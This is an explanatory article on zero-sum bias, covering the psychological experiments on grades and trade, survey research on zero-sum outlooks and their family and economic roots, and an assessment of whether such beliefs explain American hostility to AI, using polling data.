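# Zero-sum bias as an explanation of hostility to AI and of AI race thinking

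## What zero-sum bias is and how it was shown

Zero-sum bias is the tendency to judge that one party's gain must be another party's loss when this is not so. For example, people may assume that a country can profit from trade only if its trading partner loses. The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Negotiation researchers have long described a similar "fixed-pie bias", in which bargainers assume that their interests oppose the other side's even where they do not. The psychologist Daniel Meegan gave zero-sum bias its present name in 2010. Commentators now use it to explain why many people dislike artificial intelligence (AI) and why the companies and governments that develop AI see themselves in a race. Whether it can explain either depends on what exactly the bias is and how good the evidence for it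 is.

### Definitions

A situation is zero-sum if whatever one party gains, the others lose in equal amount. If two friends bet $10 on a coin toss, one ends up $10 richer and the other $10 poorer, so the changes add up to zero. Every other situation is non-zero-sum, including some where everyone gains and some where one person gains more than another loses. Suppose a baker sells a loaf that cost her $2 to make for $4, and the customer would have paid up to $7. The baker is $2 better off and the customer $3. Now suppose a workshop owner buys a machine that earns her an extra $100 a day, and dismisses the man who did the work by hand. He finds another job that pays $60 a day less. Together they are $40 a day better off, even though he has lost $60 a day.

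The zero-sum error would be to think that the owner's $100 must have come, dollar for dollar, from other people. A worker who fears ending up like this man is not making that error. The owner could pay the man his $60 and still keep $40, but until she does, he is $60 worse off. The worker may be wrong about the facts (his next job may pay better), but that is a different mistake.

Calling a belief a zero-sum bias requires showing both that the person judges the situation to be zero-sum and that the situation is not. A survey or an experiment can show what the person thinks, but questioning people cannot show how the gains and losses actually fall. "Zero-sum belief" is the more neutral term for the belief that some people gain at others' expense, whether or not it is correct.

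### Meegan's grade experiments

An experiment on the bias therefore needs a setting that is indisputably non-zero-sum. Meegan (2010), in *Zero-sum bias*, used his own university, Guelph in Canada, which forbids instructors to grade on a curve. They can't ration high grades by ranking students against each other, and must grade each student's work against a fixed standard. If everyone does excellent work, everyone should get an A, so one student's A doesn't make another's less likely.

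Meegan asked undergraduates to imagine a course in which each of 20 students gives a graded presentation. He showed them a chart of the first 19 grades and asked which grade (A, B, C, D or F) the twentieth presenter would most likely get. In the first experiment, 278 students saw a chart with mostly high grades and another 278 saw a symmetrical one. If grading standards are fixed, mostly high grades suggest generous marking, so the twentieth presenter should expect to do well too. Someone who thinks the number of high grades is limited will instead expect a lower grade, because the high ones have already been given out.

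The second experiment, with 308 students, compared a chart of mostly low grades with the symmetrical one. In the third, all 368 students saw the chart of mostly high grades, and half also read a reminder that university policy rules out any fixed number of As and Bs. Meegan gives the total number of students who chose each grade and a test statistic for the difference between groups. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

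| Experiment | What the students saw | Students | Predicted A or B | Predicted C | Predicted D or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly high grades | 278 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| 1 | Symmetrical grades | 278 | 72% | 23% | 4% |
| 2 | Mostly low grades | 154 | 55% | 31% | 15% |
| 2 | Symmetrical grades | 154 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 3 | Mostly high grades, with reminder | 184 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | Mostly high grades, no reminder | 184 | 47% | 30% | 22% |

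In the first experiment, seeing a chart with a run of high grades made students predict significantly fewer As and Bs and significantly more Ds and Fs, which is the zero-sum pattern. The bias changed the predictions of about one student in five, and half of the students who saw that chart still predicted an A or a B.

A run of low grades did not have the opposite effect. If students had thought of grades as limited in this case too, they should have concluded that plenty of high ones were left. Instead, predictions of high grades fell somewhat (not significantly) and predictions of a D rose significantly, as one would expect if students had concluded that the marker was strict. Meegan's explanation is that people think much more about what they might lose when others gain than about what might become available when others lose.

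The reminder in the third experiment cut predictions of a D or an F from 22% to 8%. Predictions of As and Bs also rose, but neither increase was statistically significant. Some students may not have known the rule against relative grading, in which case their predictions would reflect missing information more than a bias. But Meegan notes that the local primary and secondary schools also forbid relative grading, so most of these students had hardly encountered it.

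Meegan allows for other explanations. Very high grades are rare in practice, because the quality of students' work nearly always clusters around a middling average, and instructors know this. A student who has noticed this has some reason to doubt that a twentieth high grade will follow nineteen good ones. This explanation seems partly right, but it would justify predicting more Cs, and students mainly predicted more Ds and Fs. A general feeling that runs even out can't explain the results either, because a run of low grades would then have raised predictions of high ones, and it did not. Meegan also suggests that students, who grow up competing with their peers for a limited number of good careers, may have learned to treat everything connected with school as a contest. This explanation is harder to dismiss, and it would mean that the bias is real but learned.

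Meegan leans towards an evolutionary account. Early humans lived in small groups with limited food, mates and high rank, so one person's gain often was another's loss, and a quick rule that assumed this would have been useful. It would also explain why the bias runs in only one direction, since in such a group it helps to watch who is taking the good things. However, Meegan says that his experiments do not establish this account, because they provide only psychological evidence. Later theoretical work gives further reason for caution. In *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, Gavrilets and Seabright (2025) modelled populations in which some individuals tend to see the world as zero-sum and others as positive-sum (a world in which the total can grow). When individuals meet at random, selection favours whichever belief is more accurate, so selection alone would not explain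 an evolved bias. Inaccurate beliefs can survive if like-minded individuals mostly meet each other, or if people conform to those around them.

### Why people think that one side of a trade loses

Grades are a special case, and buying and selling is far more common. Economists' standard argument is that both sides gain from a trade, because nobody has to trade, so the buyer must value the goods above the price and the seller must value them below it. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, tested whether ordinary people see it this way. They recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 86 who passed their check questions. Each participant read about 12 everyday exchanges: four purchases of goods, four purchases of services and four barters. In one, "Sally" pays "Tony" $30 for a shirt,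 and in another, two neighbours swap soy sauce for vinegar. Participants rated how well off each party was afterwards, from −5 (worse than before) to 5 (better than before).

On average, participants judged the buyer to be worse off in 2.54 of the eight purchases and the seller in only 0.49. In the barters, by contrast, they often thought a trader ended up neither better nor worse off. Overall, 88% of participants judged at least one of the 12 exchanges to have brought no overall gain, though a single such judgment was enough to be counted. The average participant said this of about a fifth of the purchases and about half of the barters.

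The same three researchers expanded this work into a longer article, *Win–Win Denial* (2022). When participants considered the purchase of a Toyota for $33,000, about 40% thought that the seller had gained and the buyer had lost. Yet the average ratings were 3.09 for the seller and almost exactly zero for the buyer, so on average participants saw a net gain that went entirely to the seller. The article's title therefore describes the finding better than "zero-sum thinking" does, because people can deny that both parties win without believing that one party's gain equals the other's loss.

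Johnson and his colleagues propose two mechanisms. People may treat money as wealth in itself, so that whoever hands it over seems poorer regardless of what he gets in return. They call this intuitive mercantilism, after the old doctrine that a nation's wealth consists of its gold. People may also fail to take the buyer's perspective, and ask whether they would want the shirt themselves instead of whether Sally does. To test the second mechanism, the researchers gave new participants the same exchanges with a reason for each. Even with an almost empty reason ("Sally made the purchase because she wanted the shirt"), the share who thought at least one exchange produced no overall gain dropped from 88% to 39%. With more detailed reasons, it was 41%. Participants in both versions still rated buyers as worse off than sellers, so the researchers think intuitive mercantilism is also needed to explain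 the results.

A further study in *Win–Win Denial* tested whether participants took "better off" to mean "has more cash". It defined the term to include convenience, health and pleasure, and excluded anyone who misapplied the definition in practice questions. The 69 people in the main analysis had also agreed that every party preferred what they received. When the questions about preference did not come first, participants still judged buyers worse off in an average of 0.83 of two purchases, compared with 0.04 for sellers. So misunderstanding the term does not explain the result, and neither, it seems, does suspicion that the seller had cheated. The participants' judgments about purchases can be defended to some extent, since people do regret things they wanted when they bought them, and car buyers often know less than the dealer. It is much harder to defend the view that neither of two neighbours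 benefited when they chose to swap soy sauce for vinegar.

The barter results also count against two evolutionary accounts of how people think about exchange. People found the gains from barter harder to see than the gains from a sale, but they should have found them easier to see if human minds had evolved to understand barter and were confused only by money. Davidai and Tepper (2023), in *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, a review of the field, also point out that people are less inclined to see a winner and a loser in barter than in a sale. If minds had evolved to expect a loser in every exchange, that expectation should be strongest in barter, the older form.

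### Why a rival's success seems to cost more than one's own

In a zero-sum situation, one side's gain is the other's loss, whichever side gains. Yet in seven studies on international relations, party politics, negotiation and the workplace, Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found that participants were more willing to believe that others succeed at their expense than that they succeed at others' expense. Americans tended to think that China's gains harm the United States but that American gains benefit everyone, including China. Republicans and Democrats each thought that the other party's success helps only its own voters and that their own party's success helps everyone. These beliefs contradict each other, so at least one side must be wrong, whatever the actual effects of either party's policies.

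The asymmetry disappeared when participants judged relationships between other parties. Roberts and Davidai attribute the asymmetry to feeling threatened. The more threatened people felt by a rival country, party or colleague, the more they saw the rival's gains as their own loss, but feeling threatened did not affect how much they saw their own gains as the rival's loss. Reassuring people about their own side's strengths eliminated the asymmetry. Affirming America's advantage made Americans less likely to see the relationship with China as zero-sum.

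Threat may not fully explain zero-sum thinking. In a sample of 1,873 people, Tolkin (2022) found that merely thinking about sports, which threaten hardly anyone, also increases it. In *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, Smithson and Shou (2016) took six statements of the form "the more for A, the less for B" and rearranged each into versions that should mean the same. For five of the six, their 395 American respondents clearly preferred some versions to others. They found it more believable, for example, that the rich get richer while the poor get poorer than that the poor get richer while the rich get poorer. Smithson and Shou are careful not to call these patterns biases, and they explain several of them by beliefs about who holds power over whom. For example, an employer can take hours from a worker's private life more easily than the worker can take them back.

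### How well the findings hold up

Davidai and Tepper list studies of zero-sum belief in more than a dozen areas, from immigration to romantic love, and conclude that threat, a sense of scarcity and a lack of deliberation encourage it. This is replication in a loose sense, since many teams have found something similar with different materials. Davidai and Tepper mention no direct repetition of the grade experiments. They describe Meegan's students as biased "even in an explicitly non-zero-sum context", which is too strong, since most of the effect on low predictions disappeared once he made the context explicit. The gap between buyers and sellers is better supported, because it appeared in every study in *Win–Win Denial*, with 1,188 participants in all, though the same team ran them. The review is not an independent check on the asymmetry between one's own gains and a rival's, because Davidai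 is an author of both papers. Davidai and Tepper also note that in some areas, including immigration, people are as likely to lack zero-sum beliefs as to hold them.

*Second-order zero-sum misbeliefs* (2025), which reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants, also found that people consistently overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are, partly because they think of others as purely self-interested.

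Meegan also worried in his original paper that publicising the bias might lead people to dismiss correct zero-sum conclusions. His example was trade. Some trade has made one side richer and the other poorer, so an advocate of a new agreement cannot simply point to earlier ones that benefited both countries, and has to show that this one is likely to do so.

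## Zero-sum belief as a general outlook, and where it comes from

The experiments on grades and purchases concern single judgments. Someone who mistakes the sale of a shirt for a zero-sum exchange may not see the rest of life that way. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) points out that most research on zero-sum belief has dealt with particular subjects, such as the job market. Some psychologists and economists have instead asked whether certain people expect one person's gain to mean another's loss, whatever the subject, and which experiences might have led them to expect this.

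### The Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale

*Belief in a zero-sum game as a social axiom*, a 2015 paper by the Polish psychologists Różycka-Tran, Boski and Wojciszke, introduced a questionnaire for measuring this outlook. A social axiom is a very general belief about how the world works that guides how people deal with others. This one holds that social relations are antagonistic because the world contains a finite amount of goods, so when one person wins, others lose. On the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, people rate how far they agree with eight statements. One is "If someone gets richer it means that someone else gets poorer", and another compares life to a tennis game.

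Some of the scale's statements are not strictly zero-sum. One is that a person who does much for others loses by it, which is a view about whether kindness benefits the person who is kind. Another is that a few people acquire their wealth at the expense of many, and someone could accept that while also believing that total wealth grows. The scale therefore measures how antagonistic people think social relations are, which is broader than zero-sum belief.

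The psychologists first tried the scale on about 1,100 Poles and then on 6,138 people, mostly students, in 37 countries. Dolan (2015) reports in *Belief in a zero-sum game*, a news report on the research, that people with high scores trusted others less, had lower self-esteem and belonged to a lower social class. The psychologists think the belief comforts people who have done badly, because it lets them blame their failures on the selfishness of others. But distrust may well be a cause of zero-sum belief, as Rudnev remarks in *Belief in a Zero-Sum Game by Różycka-Tran, Boski & Wojciszke*, a review of the psychologists' article.

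Scores were higher in poorer countries and in collectivist ones, where people expect their relatives or group to look after them in return for loyalty. Most of the country-level correlations in the 2015 study disappeared once the psychologists controlled for national income, but the one with collectivism remained. Rudnev also finds the ranking of countries odd, since Taiwan, Singapore, Spain and Portugal all scored fairly high and none of them is poor. *A Warrior Society* (Różycka-Tran, Jurek and colleagues, 2019) later found higher scores in countries with high military spending.

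A larger study, *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* (Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues, 2018), combined answers from 11,368 students in 43 countries to see whether the scale measures the same thing when comparing countries as when comparing individuals. The average score was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the disagreeing side. Country averages ranged from 2.89 in the Czech Republic to 4.34 in Taiwan, with the United States at 3.30 and China at 4.07. Only about 8% of the variation was between countries and the rest was between people in the same country, so nationality is a poor guide to what any one person believes.

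Answers to the statements were related in the same way at both levels, but the strictest statistical model, which assumes that only the shared outlook affects a country's answers, did not fit. Something else also affected the national averages for five of the eight statements, so a gap between two countries may partly reflect differences in how their students read the statements.

The researchers acknowledge that students cannot represent whole societies. The students were mostly about 21 and studying social sciences or business. This limitation matters most for the link with national income, because students in a poor country are often much better off than other people there.

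### A survey of 20,400 Americans

Economists came to the subject through the anthropologist George Foster, who studied villagers in rural Mexico in the 1960s. Foster thought the villagers held an "image of limited good", meaning they assumed that the village's wealth was fixed, so a neighbour who got ahead must have taken something from the rest. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, asked whether the same idea helps explain opinion in a rich modern country. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents online in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. The sample broadly resembled the population in age, race, income and other respects.

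Respondents said how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with four statements:

- When one ethnic group gets richer, other ethnic groups generally lose by it.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- If one country makes more money in international trade, the other country generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others.

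People who saw one of these situations as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too, though with many exceptions. The answers to every pair of questions correlated positively, at between 0.29 and 0.57 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This held even though, to some extent, liberals agreed about the rich and disagreed about immigrants, and conservatives did the opposite, as one might expect.

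The economists combined the four answers into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of their variation as possible. The four weights were similar, and a plain average gives almost identical results. They rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1. The average on this zero-sum index is about 0.51, and the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average) is about 0.21.

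Chinoy and colleagues say that their measure also covers negative-sum belief, the view that the losers lose more than the winners gain. It covers some positive-sum cases too, since someone could agree that the workshop owner gained at the expense of the man her machine replaced, even though the total grew. A high score therefore means that someone expects some people's gains to come at others' expense, but it doesn't show that they think the gains and losses are equal, or that they are mistaken.

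Black respondents averaged 0.58, the highest of any racial group, and Asian Americans scored lowest. Younger people scored higher than older people, and households with incomes under $25,000 scored higher than richer ones. Republicans scored somewhat lower than Democrats on average, but the two parties overlapped heavily, and Republicans gave more zero-sum answers to the citizenship question. In EIG's podcast interview *The Roots of our Zero-Sum Moment* (2026), Stefanie Stantcheva, one of the four economists, calls the outlook "very evenly spread across the political spectrum". The averages support only the weaker claim that a person's party is a poor guide to how zero-sum their outlook is.

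### What the outlook goes with in politics

People with high scores tended to favour redistribution from rich to poor, affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and tighter limits on immigration. This combination fits neither party's programme, but it makes sense if one believes that some groups gain by hurting others. On that view, redistribution and affirmative action repair harm, and limiting immigration prevents it. The index also helps to explain disagreements within parties. The most zero-sum Democrats were keener than other Democrats to restrict immigration, and the most zero-sum Republicans were keener than other Republicans on redistribution.

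The links are modest. Among people without recent immigrant ancestors, moving from the bottom of the index to the top goes with a rise of about 0.17 in anti-immigration attitudes, which the economists also scored from 0 to 1. Hardly any two people are that far apart on the index. A difference of one standard deviation on the index goes with a rise of about 0.04, or 15% of a standard deviation, in anti-immigration attitudes. Still, the index generally predicted policy views better than other beliefs economists often study, such as trust in other people.

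The link between zero-sum belief and policy views could be partly circular, because a question about whether non-citizens gain at citizens' expense is already close to a question about immigration. Chinoy and colleagues therefore recalculated the index for each policy without the question nearest to it. This roughly halved the coefficients (from 0.17 to 0.07 for immigration), but all of them remained clearly different from zero. So about half of the original link may have come from people expressing the same opinion twice. What remained is the best evidence in the survey that a general outlook matters.

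Self-interest does not seem to explain the results either. The link between the index and support for redistribution was stronger in households earning over $100,000, which would presumably pay for it, than in those earning under $25,000.

The economists also found that zero-sum respondents were more likely to support spending on national defence. They mention this only in a footnote, together with support for legal abortion and for gun rights, and don't explain any of the three.

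### Family history and economic growth

Chinoy and colleagues think that people first learn this outlook from experience. Where the economy does not grow, or where some people live by coercing others, one person's gain often is another's loss. People there come to expect this and pass the expectation on to their children, who may keep it after conditions have changed. The economists could not observe this process over four generations, so they asked respondents about their parents and grandparents and checked whether those with the relevant family histories scored differently. The differences below allow for age, sex, education, party, race and state of residence, among other things.

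| Experience | Difference in zero-sum index |
|---|---|
| Respondent's household one step better off than the parents' household | −0.022 |
| Parents' household one step better off than the grandparents' | −0.024 |
| Grandparents' household one step better off than the great-grandparents' | −0.019 |
| Respondent immigrated to the United States | −0.041 |
| A parent immigrated | −0.029 |
| A grandparent immigrated | about 0 |
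| Enslaved ancestor, Black respondents | +0.020 |
| Enslaved ancestor, White respondents | +0.144 |

**Mobility.** Respondents rated the income of their own household and of earlier generations on their father's side on a five-step scale from "far below average" to "far above average". Each step up between generations was associated with a zero-sum score about a tenth of a standard deviation lower. Using the family's occupations instead of remembered incomes gave results in the same direction.

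Two details fit the theory poorly. Only upward mobility mattered. People whose families had moved down were not significantly more zero-sum, though one would expect their experience to have made them so. The economists note this asymmetry and leave it for future research. The mobility scale also measures income relative to other families, and not everybody can rise relative to the average, so a family's rise on this scale is no evidence that everyone can gain together.

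Immigrants held the weakest zero-sum beliefs, followed by their children, and the difference had disappeared by the third generation. The economists suggest that immigrants learned from experience that one person's gain need not be another's loss, because they usually improved their own lives without making anyone else worse off. But people who think that success abroad is possible may also be more willing to emigrate. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

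The economists also found that people whose grandparents grew up in counties that took in many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 were less zero-sum in their thinking, even after accounting for immigrants in their own families. The effect is tiny, about 0.005 on the index for a typical difference between counties.

Slavery is a clear case of some people gaining at others' expense. Black respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor scored slightly higher on zero-sum belief than other Black respondents, though 44% did not know whether they had one, and the economists counted these as having none. People of any race also scored higher if they grew up in counties where slavery was common in 1860.

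The much larger difference among White respondents is harder to interpret. The economists argue that slavery and the racism that followed it affected all Black Americans, so having an enslaved ancestor makes less difference among them. Faulty answers may also have contributed. In the later waves, which gave respondents a list of historical episodes, nearly 5% said that the wartime internment of Japanese Americans applied to their ancestors. The United States interned about 120,000 people, so the true share must be far smaller. Someone who tends to say yes to survey questions would report ancestors who went through these episodes and would also score high on the index, because agreement always counts as zero-sum. Chinoy and colleagues report that their core results hold among the most attentive respondents and with reworded questions, which reduces this problem but doesn't fully remove it.

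Americans born in the 1940s and 1950s grew up while the incomes of the poorer half of the population were rising fast, and they are less zero-sum in their thinking than Americans who grew up after 1970, when those incomes rose slowly or fell. Age could also explain this difference, because within one country the people who grew up in the good years are also older. To separate the two explanations, the economists used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in 72 countries to choose a point between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Countries boomed and stagnated at different times, so the economists could compare people of the same age who grew up in better and worse conditions.

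People whose countries' economies grew faster during their first 20 years had less zero-sum views. The effect is again small. Growth that was five percentage points a year faster, a very large difference, goes with a score only about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The single question is also a rough substitute for the index, since the correlation between them was only 0.18 when the economists put both to 8,801 Americans.

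The result on growth is the most convincing of these because it does not depend on what people remember about their great-grandparents. The family results do depend on such memories, and a person's outlook may colour them. Someone who believes that the rich always win may remember a grandfather as held down, while a more cheerful cousin remembers him as modestly successful. Even if the memories are accurate, the outlook could have come from schools, neighbours and churches rather than from the family. The evidence is consistent with families handing down a lesson from their experience, but it does not establish that they do, and the effects are too small to explain most of the differences between people.

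### Do people grow out of it?

If growth in childhood shapes the outlook, today's young Americans should stay fairly zero-sum as they age. Stantcheva says in the EIG interview that the age gap is "very much a generational effect". Vazquez-Olivieri, Kricheli-Katz and Keysar (2025), in *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations*, think people also become less zero-sum as they get older.

In four online studies with 2,473 participants, young adults held stronger general zero-sum beliefs than people over about 60. In the first study, 18-to-30-year-olds averaged 4.39 on the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, while 65-to-80-year-olds averaged 3.52. Older people thought more positively and were less short of money, and both differences seemed to account for part of the gap, but slower mental processing did not.

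These studies also link the general outlook to zero-sum bias in a particular case. Participants read about a firm that rates employees against expectations rather than against each other, much as Meegan's university graded its students. In all four studies, people with stronger general zero-sum beliefs were more likely to mistakenly call this system zero-sum. But age made much less difference to this judgment than to the general beliefs, and in the fourth study middle-aged participants made the mistake most often.

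The researchers compared World Values Survey answers from the 1990s and the 2010s to separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. They conclude that both matter, but the analysis is too fragile to support this. A person's age and year of birth together almost fix the year of the survey, so the effects of the three are very hard to separate statistically. Older people came out as more zero-sum before the researchers controlled for the survey round, and as less zero-sum afterwards. The researchers also write that people born later are more zero-sum, but the estimate in their results table has the opposite sign and is not statistically significant.

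In the raw figures across all countries, adults under 38 were more zero-sum than those over 57 by only about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, far less than the gap in the American samples. If ageing alone made people much less zero-sum, the gap should be large everywhere. The growth account fits these figures better, since in many poorer countries the young are the ones who have lived through the strongest growth. Stantcheva says that the young are the less zero-sum generation in such countries.

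### An error or a lesson of experience?

Vazquez-Olivieri and colleagues call zero-sum thinking a bias that makes people miss opportunities, but Stantcheva says in the EIG interview that it is "not just a bias", because it reflects the reality in which people live. In the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), her co-author Sahil Chinoy similarly asks for more empathy and less talk of irrationality.

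Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate how people came to hold a belief from whether it is true in the case at hand. A woman who grew up in a shrinking town, where every new job for one family meant one fewer for another, was right to see the town's jobs as zero-sum. If she moves to a growing city and assumes the same there, she is mistaken, though not foolish. Chinoy and colleagues allow for this when they write that the outlook may outlast the conditions that produced it, which they call "cultural mismatch".

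Their survey cannot show how often it happens, because it never tests whether respondents are right. Informed people disagree about whether one income class usually grows rich at the expense of others, and the answer surely depends on the class and the decade. The questions in the grade and workplace experiments do have right answers, but the experiments are artificial and provide little evidence of how often zero-sum belief misleads people in ordinary life. Trade falls in between. Stantcheva points out that it can enrich a country while some workers lose their jobs, and that many people feel nobody has compensated them. A worker in that position who says that other people gained at his expense is not mistaken.

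How we explain zero-sum belief affects how we should respond to it. Różycka-Tran and colleagues suggest teaching people to notice situations in which everyone can gain. Stantcheva would rather change the situations through policies, such as better public education, that increase the total gains and share them more widely. Teaching should help a student who thinks a classmate's A leaves fewer As for her, but it will not help someone looking for a flat in New York, where only one of the applicants for each flat can get the lease. The remedy there is to build more flats.

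## Whether zero-sum belief explains hostility to AI

If disappointing growth makes people think in more zero-sum terms, it might also make them wary of new technology. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this argument about AI in *Why Americans fear the AI future* (March 2023), four months after the release of ChatGPT.

### Smith's argument

Smith begins with a puzzle. Americans seem far more pessimistic about AI than they were about the internet or industrial technology, and far more pessimistic than the Chinese. In a 2018 survey, 65% of Chinese people were optimistic that AI would create jobs rather than destroy them, compared with 23% of Americans. His explanation has three steps:

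1. For most of the last four decades, Americans watched technology fail to produce the fast, widely shared income growth it had produced before.
2. This made them think of their economy as more zero-sum.
3. They therefore fear that any new technology will simply create more winners and more losers.

Smith adds that this has kept Americans from seeing that AI might reverse the pattern. He also cites other factors, including ordinary fear of the unknown and perhaps America's decline relative to China.

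The fear in the third step is not strictly zero-sum, because a technology that creates winners and losers can still increase the total, as the workshop owner's machine did. Smith is in effect accusing Americans of overlooking a possible good outcome, which is a weaker charge than believing something false.

Smith returns to the puzzle in a later essay, *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?*, without mentioning zero-sum belief. He attacks the arguments of AI's critics, especially the claim that data centres are draining the water supply. He blames the success of these arguments on motivated reasoning, saying that people who already dislike AI will believe whatever supports their dislike. This may explain why bad arguments spread, but not why people disliked AI to begin with.

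Ravi Kumar and two colleagues made a broader version of the zero-sum argument in *Time* (*We Need to Eradicate Zero-Sum Thinking in the Age of AI*, 2025). They wrote that scarcity taught people to think in zero-sum terms and that AI could end this by making expertise cheap. Kumar is chief executive of Cognizant, an IT services company, so he has a commercial interest in persuading businesses to adopt AI. His examples of zero-sum narratives include chief executives' predictions that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Those predictions may be wrong, but a person can make them and still expect the economy as a whole to grow. Kumar also reports that AI has made Cognizant's junior developers up to 37% more productive. That shows the total can grow, but not how much of the gain the developers will get. Kumar uses the bias in the way Meegan feared when he warned that people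 might cite it to dismiss correct conclusions.

### Experiments on autonomy and identity

The most direct tests of a link between zero-sum belief and dislike of AI concern autonomy rather than income. In *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products*, Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis (2023) studied whether consumers think a product's autonomy comes at the expense of their own. In *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, the same researchers (Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis) extended the idea to new technology in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to initiate and carry out actions independently. They ran two surveys with representative samples, three experiments and a field study on social media, with a combined sample of 39,004.

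Most respondents thought technology gains autonomy at people's expense. The researchers conclude that this belief causes people to avoid new technology. They could reduce this aversion by persuading people that the amount of autonomy is not fixed, or by aligning the technology's goals with the user's.

Whether the belief is a bias depends on the product. Goergen and colleagues argue that autonomous products increase their owners' autonomy by saving time and doing chores. That is plausible for a robot vacuum cleaner. But someone who enjoys driving gives something up when the car steers itself, and a warehouse worker whose employer lets software plan her shifts may gain no free time.

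*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies in which zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI caused aversion to AI. Wang argues that people with these beliefs see AI as a threat to what makes them human, and defend themselves by denying that AI is competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people and when humans and AI shared the task. It was weaker when the task was dangerous, which fits Wang's explanation, since few people's identity depends on doing dangerous work. Wang's conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of people's aversion these beliefs account for.

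These experiments make it plausible that some people dislike AI because they think humans lose whatever it gains. But Smith's argument is about people who fear losing income to other people, such as business owners and better-placed workers, whereas people in these studies fear losing autonomy or status to a machine. A man might be content to let a robot mow his lawn and still expect AI to enrich his employer at his expense. The studies also don't connect these beliefs with slow growth.

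### Whether the most zero-sum groups are the most hostile

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

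If zero-sum belief explains much of this hostility, the most zero-sum groups should be the most hostile. The polls do not measure zero-sum belief, so the comparisons below combine separate surveys and are only inferences. Groups can differ in both zero-sum belief and hostility to AI without one causing the other, and a link between the two among individuals can disappear in group averages.

Democrats score somewhat higher than Republicans on Chinoy and colleagues' zero-sum index, which uses data collected between 2020 and 2023. At about that time, Democrats were less worried about AI than Republicans were. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited. In Pew's 2026 survey, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 56% to 49%.

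**Age.** Younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
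| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Until 2025, worry rose with age, which is the opposite of what the zero-sum account predicts. The over-65s remain the most worried, but young adults have since nearly caught up. A question about jobs is closer to Smith's argument, and the answers fit it better. In 2026, 63% of the over-65s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 72% to 74% of the younger groups.

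**Income and education.** The poorest households score highest on the zero-sum index, and low earners also tend to worry more about AI. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey of over 1,500 American workers, found that those earning under $50,000 a year were 8 to 9 points more likely than others to see AI as a threat to their own careers. But low earners usually have less money to fall back on, so self-interest could also explain their worry. Education fits the zero-sum explanation less well. More educated people are generally less zero-sum, yet college graduates were the most worried about losing jobs to AI in a poll reported in da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. EIG found no significant difference by education.

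Differences between countries seem to support Smith at first. eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact* reports that the United States and Italy were the most concerned in a 2025 Pew survey, while only 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were mainly concerned. In a later survey described by GZERO Media (2026), Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive about AI's effect on society. Several of these countries have grown much faster than Italy or the United States in recent decades.

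The difficulty is in Smith's second step. Chinese students scored higher than American students on the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, so China, which Smith presents as optimistic about AI, may be the more zero-sum of the two countries. Growth may therefore affect attitudes to AI mainly through something other than zero-sum belief. People whose lives have improved alongside new technology may expect further improvement.

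Two other findings point towards this simpler explanation. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The best predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. The researchers also sorted respondents into 11 groups by values and social position, and differences between the groups accounted for less than 1% of the variation in views of AI. In the American survey, EIG found that workers more often regarded AI as a danger to jobs if they thought good jobs were hard to find, felt that the country no longer valued hard work, or were dissatisfied with their careers. The differences ranged from 18 to 26 points. Pessimistic beliefs accounted for 47% of the variation explained by EIG's statistical model, against about 16% for characteristics such as age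 and party. But EIG did not ask about zero-sum belief, and a person can think good jobs are scarce without blaming anyone else's success.

### Why hostility rose so quickly

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has hardly changed since. People acquire zero-sum beliefs in childhood or from their grandparents, so these beliefs cannot have changed that much in a year. Something else must have triggered the rise, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious candidate.

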